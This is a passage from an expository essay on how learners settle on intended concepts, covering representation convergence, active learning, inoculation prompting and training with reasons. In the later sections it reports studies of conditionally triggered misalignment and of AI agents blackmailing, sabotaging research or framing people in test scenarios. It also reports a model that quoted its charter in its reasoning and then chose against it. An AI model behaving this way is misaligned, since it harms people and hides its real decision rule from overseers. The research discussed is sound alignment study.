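In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) object that in a collection of 1,024 pictures, two items may be neighbours only because nothing closer is available. When they searched 15 million captioned pictures instead, the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, the vision network might find another car in the same pose, while the language model might find a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of vision networks,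 and pairs of language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections, so having more pictures doesn't by itself explain the drop.

When each item's neighbourhood was 1 percent of the collection, agreement between pictures and text stayed about the same at every collection size. The networks therefore share broad categories. Longer captions increased agreement, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the text doesn't explain the whole gap. Koepke and colleagues also found that newer language models didn't continue the upward trend when ability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge, although the trend partly continued on two older measures of language ability.

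You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, dispute the conclusion that only local neighbourhoods converge. They connected all the items in each representation using the links with the shortest total length, then counted how many links two networks shared. This agreement about overall structure also remained after the correction and generally grew with capability, but it weakened when link lengths also had to match.

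Networks trained on pictures and text agree roughly about which things belong together, but much less about finer distinctions. This supports the natural abstraction hypothesis for broad categories such as cars and dogs. The agreement helps little with molecular smiles, because concepts that match on ordinary cases differ on unusual ones, and the measures average over ordinary pictures. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that a representation depends on both the network and the data used to test it. People also took the photographs and wrote the captions, so the agreement may partly reflect human interests.

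### Comparisons with people

Networks could resemble one another without resembling people. One way to check is to show people and models three objects, ask which is the odd one out, and look for a few dozen dimensions that predict the answers. Given a strawberry, a banana and a fire engine, a person who groups objects by kind picks the fire engine, while a person who groups them by colour picks the banana. Given a strawberry, a cherry and a blue van, both pick the van. People and models can therefore agree on most answers while relying on different dimensions.

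In *Human-like Object Concept Representations Emerge Naturally in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), Changde Du and colleagues collected 4.7 million such judgements from models, covering 1,854 objects. The 66 dimensions they extracted were largely interpretable and grouped objects much as people do. In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2025), however, Florian Mahner and colleagues found that an image network relied mostly on visual properties, while people relied more on meaning. Many of the network's dimensions looked sensible, but comparing them directly with human dimensions showed substantial differences.

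Language models' errors also looked more human than image networks' errors, perhaps again because language models learn from text that people wrote.

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025), by Chen Shani and colleagues, looked for finer agreement, using classic data on categories that included McCloskey and Glucksberg's. Language models' internal representations grouped items into categories much like the human ones. They were much poorer at reflecting how typical people consider each item. Shani and colleagues also scored each set of categories by

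cost = complexity + *β* × distortion

Complexity is how much information the categories preserve about individual items, distortion is how widely the members of each category are spread, and *β* sets the balance between them. The models' groupings scored lower, which is better, on the combined measure than human categories did. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour efficient compression while people keep distinctions that are useful in varied situations. But the comparison gives the models an advantage, because their groupings came from an algorithm that reduces this kind of spread in the models' own representations. Human categories were not fitted to those representations. The weak match on typicality is the more convincing result.

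### The same representation, a different criterion

Two systems can have identical representations and still use different parts of them as their criterion. Suppose both represent each of Bruner's cards by the same two numbers. The first is 1 if the figures are green and 0 otherwise, and the second is 1 if there are three figures and 0 otherwise. The systems would get a perfect score on any measure of alignment. But if one sorts by the first number and the other by the second, both fit all 45 of the careless experimenter's labels and give opposite answers on the other 36 cards.

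A goal can differ in the same way. The system that guards the diamond in Christiano, Cotra and Xu's vault may represent both where the diamond is and what people believe about it. Both concepts help predict distant events, so both could be natural abstractions. If Wentworth's hypothesis is true, the system is more likely to have the intended concept. Training still determines whether the system's reports or actions depend on that concept or on a neighbouring one.

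Some critics of *Magical Categories* point out that a present-day language model answers no when asked whether making molecular smiley faces would be a good idea. This counts against the view that the human concept is too intricate for a machine to learn from data. But it doesn't show that a system rewarded for producing smiles would pursue the human concept instead of whatever its reward measured. As goal misgeneralisation shows, an agent can lack the intended goal even when the information it needs is available to it.

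Convergence would still make teaching easier, because a learner with only a thousand candidate concepts may need as few as ten well-chosen examples. But an example can rule out candidates only if they differ on it, and in the vault they differ only on scenes that people misjudge.

### Learning a foreign concept

AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. It is therefore a better source of concepts unfamiliar to humans than a model trained on human text. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for such concepts by comparing the numbers AlphaZero computed internally for its preferred lines of play with those for worse lines it had considered. They defined a concept as a weighted sum of a few of these numbers that was higher for the preferred lines.

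They then kept only concepts that passed two tests. AlphaZero's games had to account for the concept better than human games did, which suggested it was new to people. And a version of the network that didn't yet have the concept had to be able to learn it from example positions. Four leading grandmasters solved puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves in those puzzles, and then tried new ones. All four did better on the new puzzles.

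The study had only four grandmasters and no comparison group, so some of their improvement may have come from practice. The teaching test had also removed concepts that another network couldn't learn from examples, so the study can't show what proportion of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. Choosing the same moves as AlphaZero also doesn't prove that the grandmasters had its concept, since they too were inferring a rule from a few examples. Still, the results give some reason to think that strong players can benefit from a machine's concepts without an explanation in words.

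A concept can be foreign to a learner and still learnable, because the learner may be able to represent a rule it might never think of. Hardly any English speaker would guess that a set of cards is "gred", but one sentence is enough to explain the word. An unfamiliar concept may take a longer description or more examples to learn, and a concept that combines thousands of features could take more than is practical.

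Models can sometimes help describe the concepts they learn. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added a new word to a small Google model, Gemma, and trained only the numbers that represent that word. In one experiment, the training examples paired the word with one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut the average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of another Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. People wouldn't expect "lack" to mean "brief", but they can easily learn to use it that way.

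Seven new words produced, on average, 92 percent of the intended change in the model's behaviour, and replacing each word with the model's longer description of it produced 83 percent. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the description produced only 32 percent of the change, while the word itself produced all of it. A person who relied on that description would have missed much of what the word did.

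## Ways to lead a learner to the intended concept

A learner may be able to represent the intended concept and still settle on another one that fits the same examples. To prevent this, a teacher can choose her examples more carefully, let the learner show her which concepts the examples still allow, or add something other than examples, such as an instruction or a reason.

### Choosing the examples

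Suppose a teacher wants a learner to find the rule "red circles" in Bruner's deck and knows that the learner considers only conjunctive rules. She starts with two cards that fit the rule and share only colour and shape. She then shows two near misses, cards that break the rule in one respect.

| Card | Label | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| One red circle, one border | yes | 15 |
| Two red circles, two borders | yes | 3 |
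| One red square, one border | no | 2 |
| One green circle, one border | no | 1 |

Three cards would not be enough. With one positive card, the learner could think the rule covers only that card. And no single near miss can rule out both "red" and "circles", because a card that did so would have to be a red circle, which belongs to the category.

The *teaching dimension* of a rule is the smallest number of labelled examples needed to exclude every other rule in the hypothesis space. It is four for "red circles" and at most five for any conjunctive rule on this deck. If the category can be any subset of the deck, the teaching dimension is 81, because the learner needs a label for every card.

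A teaching set takes little effort to use, but the teacher has to know the learner's hypothesis space to design it. Suppose the learner can also compare the number of figures with the number of borders. "Red circles with as many figures as borders" then fits all four cards but wrongly excludes one red circle inside two borders. If the learner thinks the teacher drew the positive cards at random, the size principle favours this rule by nine to one, because it covers three cards instead of nine. The teacher could rule it out by putting three borders on the second card, but then "red circles with no more figures than borders" would fit. She can exclude any rival rule she thinks of, but nobody has a list of the rival rules a neural network could learn.

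### Covering more situations

A teacher who doesn't know the hypothesis space can choose widely varied examples and hope that they include the diagnostic cases. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay on training AI systems to make ethical judgements, illustrates this with a network that learns to recognise forks. If the training set contains forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork lies between familiar cases, but the network may well misclassify a fork with two or six tines because it lies outside that range.

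The essay recommends adding new kinds of decisions to the training set, such as whether an AI system should help a user copy it out of its developer's control when the user argues persuasively that this would prevent a disaster. It also recommends varying details in the examples that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting or the length of the conversation.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested the second kind of variation at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. Their safety training consisted mostly of chats in which a user asked for something harmful. They kept the requests the same but added descriptions of unneeded software tools and more varied background instructions. The model then improved somewhat faster on tests in which an AI agent could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Perhaps the original chats had fit the narrower concept "behave well in a plain chat"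 about as well as the intended one, "behave well".

Developers can't easily know in advance how much variation is enough. A little helped a great deal in CoinRun but not in the cheese maze. Extra examples also take effort, so they will probably be sparse in the regions developers add. Someone also has to decide unclear cases, such as whether a thing with six tines is a fork. According to the essay, a system that reasons well may reject what a few examples teach about its goals if most of its other training contradicts it. Even a broad training set can't distinguish between two rules that agree in every situation its designers thought to include.

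### Finding what the examples leave open

A learner that could find the gaps in its own training examples would be easier to lead to the intended concept. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the problem of building such a learner *inductive ambiguity identification*. In its version of the tank story, a network learns to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, but all the Soviet tanks appear in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud. A better classifier would detect that its examples included no Soviet tank under cloud and query the user about one, but would make such queries only when necessary.

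*Active learning* is a partial solution. The learner keeps every hypothesis that fits the labels well enough and asks about items whose labels would rule some of them out. Taylor and colleagues object that the usual methods assume either a very simple hypothesis space or that later cases will resemble the training cases. Using the classifier could break the second assumption, for instance if the Soviets heard about it and disguised their tanks.

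Ordinary training also produces one rule, not a list of all those that fit. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, train a network to produce several. Their method, DivDis, gives one network two or more "heads", each of which produces its own answer. In their example, every cow in the labelled pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand. All the heads must label these pictures correctly. The network also receives unlabelled pictures from the setting where people will use it, and training pushes the heads' answers to these towards statistical independence. It does so by reducing their mutual information:

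mutual information = sum over all pairs of answers of *P*(*a*, *b*) × log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*) × *P*(*b*))]

Here *a* is one head's answer and *b* is another's. The sum is zero when neither answer helps to predict the other. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't work as well, because a head could disagree with another on every unlabelled picture by using the same feature in reverse. With luck, one head learns to recognise the animal and the other the background. A person then labels a few of the pictures the heads disagree on most, such as a cow in a desert, and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

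Lee and colleagues tested this on pictures of birds in which every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis scored 82.4 percent, compared with 34.8 percent for a pair of networks trained separately. With four labels from the new setting, it did better than two other methods did with 128. DivDis scored 55 percent on the worst group in a set of celebrity faces, where the misleading feature was not a perfect predictor. An older method reached 81 percent on that group when the researchers could use the worst group's score to tune the settings.

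Each training step takes about twice as much time and memory as usual. The method also needs unlabelled pictures that include the diagnostic cases. If no cow in the unlabelled set stands on sand, there are no pictures on which the heads can be trained to give different answers.

Encouraging independence can also push the heads away from the right rule. Suppose a network with two heads learns from the careless experimenter's 45 labels, with the whole deck as its unlabelled set. "Green" and "three figures" are exactly independent in the deck, since each is true of a third of the cards and both are true of a ninth. The intended rule, "green and three figures", is not independent of any rule that fits the labels. With enough weight on independence, the heads may therefore learn the two shorter rules, both of which are wrong. Labels for a card with one green square and a card with three red squares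 would at least reveal that these rules are wrong.

The method also can't help with the diamond in the vault, where people would mislabel the diagnostic cases.

### Asking about the rule

A learner with several candidate rules can ask about the rules themselves. *Inductive ambiguity* suggests that, in the tank story, a person might ask "Which of these possible categories did you mean?" and describe the difference or draw new pictures that show it. The careless experimenter could make the intended rule clear by answering one question: "Green, three figures, or both?"

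Asking the teacher about candidate rules reduces the number of labels needed, but the learner must know which rules it is considering and describe them in words the teacher understands, which even people can't always do. A learner with many candidates may also use up the teacher's patience with questions about hills and camera angles before it asks about the weather.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated a way to ask a person which concept is intended by using highlighted pictures instead of words. They trained two heads on the pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, then highlighted the part of a picture that each head relied on. One head used the digit and the other used the vehicle. Both gave the same answer, but a person who knows that the label is about vehicles can pick the second head from this ordinary training picture. The method doesn't require a diagnostic case, but it needs accurate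 highlighting and can't separate two rules that use the same part of the picture.

A learner can also propose a rule and ask for a counterexample. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Alina Beygelzimer and others that such requests can sometimes make learning exponentially faster. If a rule is wrong about one item in a million, a learner that receives labels for random items will need about a million labels, on average, to discover the mistake. A single request for a counterexample would reveal it, provided the teacher can find one. Taylor and colleagues think that using this method with complex systems would require hypotheses that are easier for people to understand.

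### Staying close to the examples

The 2016 agenda also proposes *conservative concepts*, which leave out edge cases and highly unusual examples. A learner can use them when nobody is available to answer its questions. Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary* illustrates the idea with a number game in which 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong and 4, 14 and 28 don't. "Odd numbers" is a simple rule that fits these examples. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative, and "prime numbers from 3 to 19" is more conservative still. A list of the four positive examples is the most conservative, but it isn't simple and doesn't generalise to new numbers.

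A conservative learner resembles Bruner's wholist and, like the size principle, favours small categories, but it aims to avoid dangerous mistakes. Christiano (2016) discusses a machine that has to make a safe burrito. One could show it a burrito containing botulinum toxin, labelled "no", and another for every other poison. If the machine instead stays close to the burritos it has seen, ordinary examples may be enough, because none of them contains poison.

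The drawback is that the machine will reject good things that are new. It also needs a suitable measure of closeness. If it compares burritos only by weight, colour and temperature, a poisoned one can count as typical.

### Changing what fine-tuning teaches

A developer who knows which unwanted rule the examples might teach can try to block it without changing the examples. *Concept ablation fine-tuning*, which Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this inside the model. The developer finds a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the unwanted concept and removes it during fine-tuning:

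*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *h* is the list of numbers that a layer produces, and *v* is the unwanted direction, scaled to length 1. The linear classifier with two measurements shows why this can work. If *x*₂ is always zero during training, only the weight on *x*₁ can grow. When *x*₂ is restored, its weight is still zero, so the classifier uses only *x*₁. The method requires access to the model's internals and a direction that captures the unwanted concept but not the intended one.

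*Inoculation prompting* requires changing only the training prompts. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training prompt and left it out of the test, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. The instruction already gets the model to answer in Spanish during training, so training does less to make Spanish a general habit.

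In a second paper from the same month with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) used the method against a shortcut. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews. In training, all the reviews that mentioned ambience had high ratings and all the others had low ones. The test reversed this link. Telling the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mention ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, as long as the instruction was absent in the test.

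The earlier calculation about harmful code suggests why this works. Training raised the score for harmful code from −6 to 2, and about 12 percent of the answers to other requests became harmful. Now suppose that an instruction to misbehave adds 7 to the score while it is in the prompt. The score then starts at 1, so training has to add only 1 to reach 2. This increase is split equally among the part of the score for all requests, the part for code and the effect of the instruction. When the instruction is removed after training, only about 0.3 percent of the answers to other requests are harmful. If the instruction initially adds only 1 to the score, about 2.5 percent are harmful.

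Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training usually suppressed it better afterwards. The correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.90 in four of the five cases tested. In the fifth, no prompt drew out the behaviour, but some still worked. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced a model's tendency to agree with wrong answers, but changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that inoculation prompts often failed to draw out harmful behaviour, possibly because the original model refused.

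Inoculation also reduced emergent misalignment. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the insecure-code training examples, the model gave far fewer hostile answers to unrelated questions. It still wrote insecure code, because the prompt was aimed at the broader change. Tan and colleagues suggest that asking for insecure code to use in a class works the same way, which would explain why Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment in models trained on such requests.

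### When the unwanted rule comes back

Later tests found misalignment in some of those models after all. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) asked the usual questions both in their ordinary form and with wording or formatting that resembled the training data.

| Model and remedy | Misaligned answers, ordinary form (%) | Misaligned answers, resembling training (%) |
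|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code mixed with good answers | below 0.4 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o, insecure code followed by 10,000 good answers | near 0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code requested for teaching | near 0 | 7.1 |

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes for poisonous fish dishes mixed with harmless recipes for other food. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, but when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes fit the rule "do harm when the sea comes up" as well as they fit "avoid harm everywhere," and they had not taught the model the second rule.

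Inoculated models had a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained ten copies of GPT-4.1 on a set that included 90 harmless-looking answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without that prompt, seven copies claimed to be Hitler at most 1 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent for models trained without the prompt. When tested with it, those seven nearly always made the claim. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the claim back. With a different inoculation prompt, the claim returned only when the test wording was very close to that prompt.

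Training a model on answers it wrote itself also helped. In an experiment with deliberately wrong trivia answers, 11.6 percent of GPT-4.1's answers were misaligned with the inoculation prompt when it was trained on its own answers, compared with 21.6 percent when it was trained on another model's.

These remedies still reduce total misbehaviour, so they may be worth using. But a developer who tests only ordinary questions will overestimate how well they worked. Owain Evans, one of the researchers, told Qureshi (2026) that if a billion people use a chatbot each month, even a one-in-a-thousand chance of serious misbehaviour will affect many of them.

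### Adding reasons

Another approach is to give the learner the reasons for the labels. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without reasons, using Claude Sonnet 4 and three kinds of fictional dilemma in which an AI agent could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Size (tokens) | Misaligned behaviour (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
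| An AI declines to misbehave in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15 |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3 |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1 |
| An AI advises people who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1 |

A token is a word or part of a word. The last row is the most impressive because it used far less training data, and that data least resembled the test. An AI that had only learned which action to avoid in one kind of story would have gained little from advising people about their own situations.

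The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of better answers in general. To make the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles for its behaviour. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to 19 percent, but the rewriting could have improved the answers in many ways besides adding reasons. The tests also covered only a few scenarios, and Anthropic ran them on its own models.

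Principles can also come before the examples. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* with a model that assigns ships to trade routes. They first trained it on 190 million tokens of documents describing dispatchers who either followed a charter of seven rules or maximised profit. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice, and tested it on cases where the motives conflicted.

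| Documents | Examples | Choices that followed the documents (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | all ambiguous | 90 |
| Charter | 2% favour profit | 13 |
| Profit | all ambiguous | 92 |
| Profit | 2% favour the charter | 46 |

When the examples left the choice open, the documents settled it, as a teacher would want a stated principle to do. But 164 examples that contradicted the documents were enough to change most of the model's choices in the first case and about half in the second. A learner could reasonably give those examples a lot of weight, because they were the only diagnostic cases in the set. This helps if the examples are right and the documents are wrong, but it also means the stated principle offers little protection if the examples are labelling mistakes.

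The charter documents were also of only limited help with rules that the later examples never illustrated. When the examples covered five of the seven rules, the largest model followed the other two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent without the documents. The benefit shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two rules with descriptions. A principle without examples therefore has some effect on what a model does, but much less than one with examples.

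Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such documents lasted through reinforcement learning, while Baines and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could remove most of them. This may be because Anthropic rewarded harmless behaviour, which was consistent with its documents, whereas the ship dispatcher earned the same reward under either motive. Baines and colleagues also caution that their methods may differ from those of the leading AI companies.

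After reinforcement learning, the dispatcher sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its written reasoning, then chose the more profitable ship. The version trained on 2 percent conflicting examples still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as the version that obeyed it. Asking either model about its principles would not have revealed which rule it used to choose ships.
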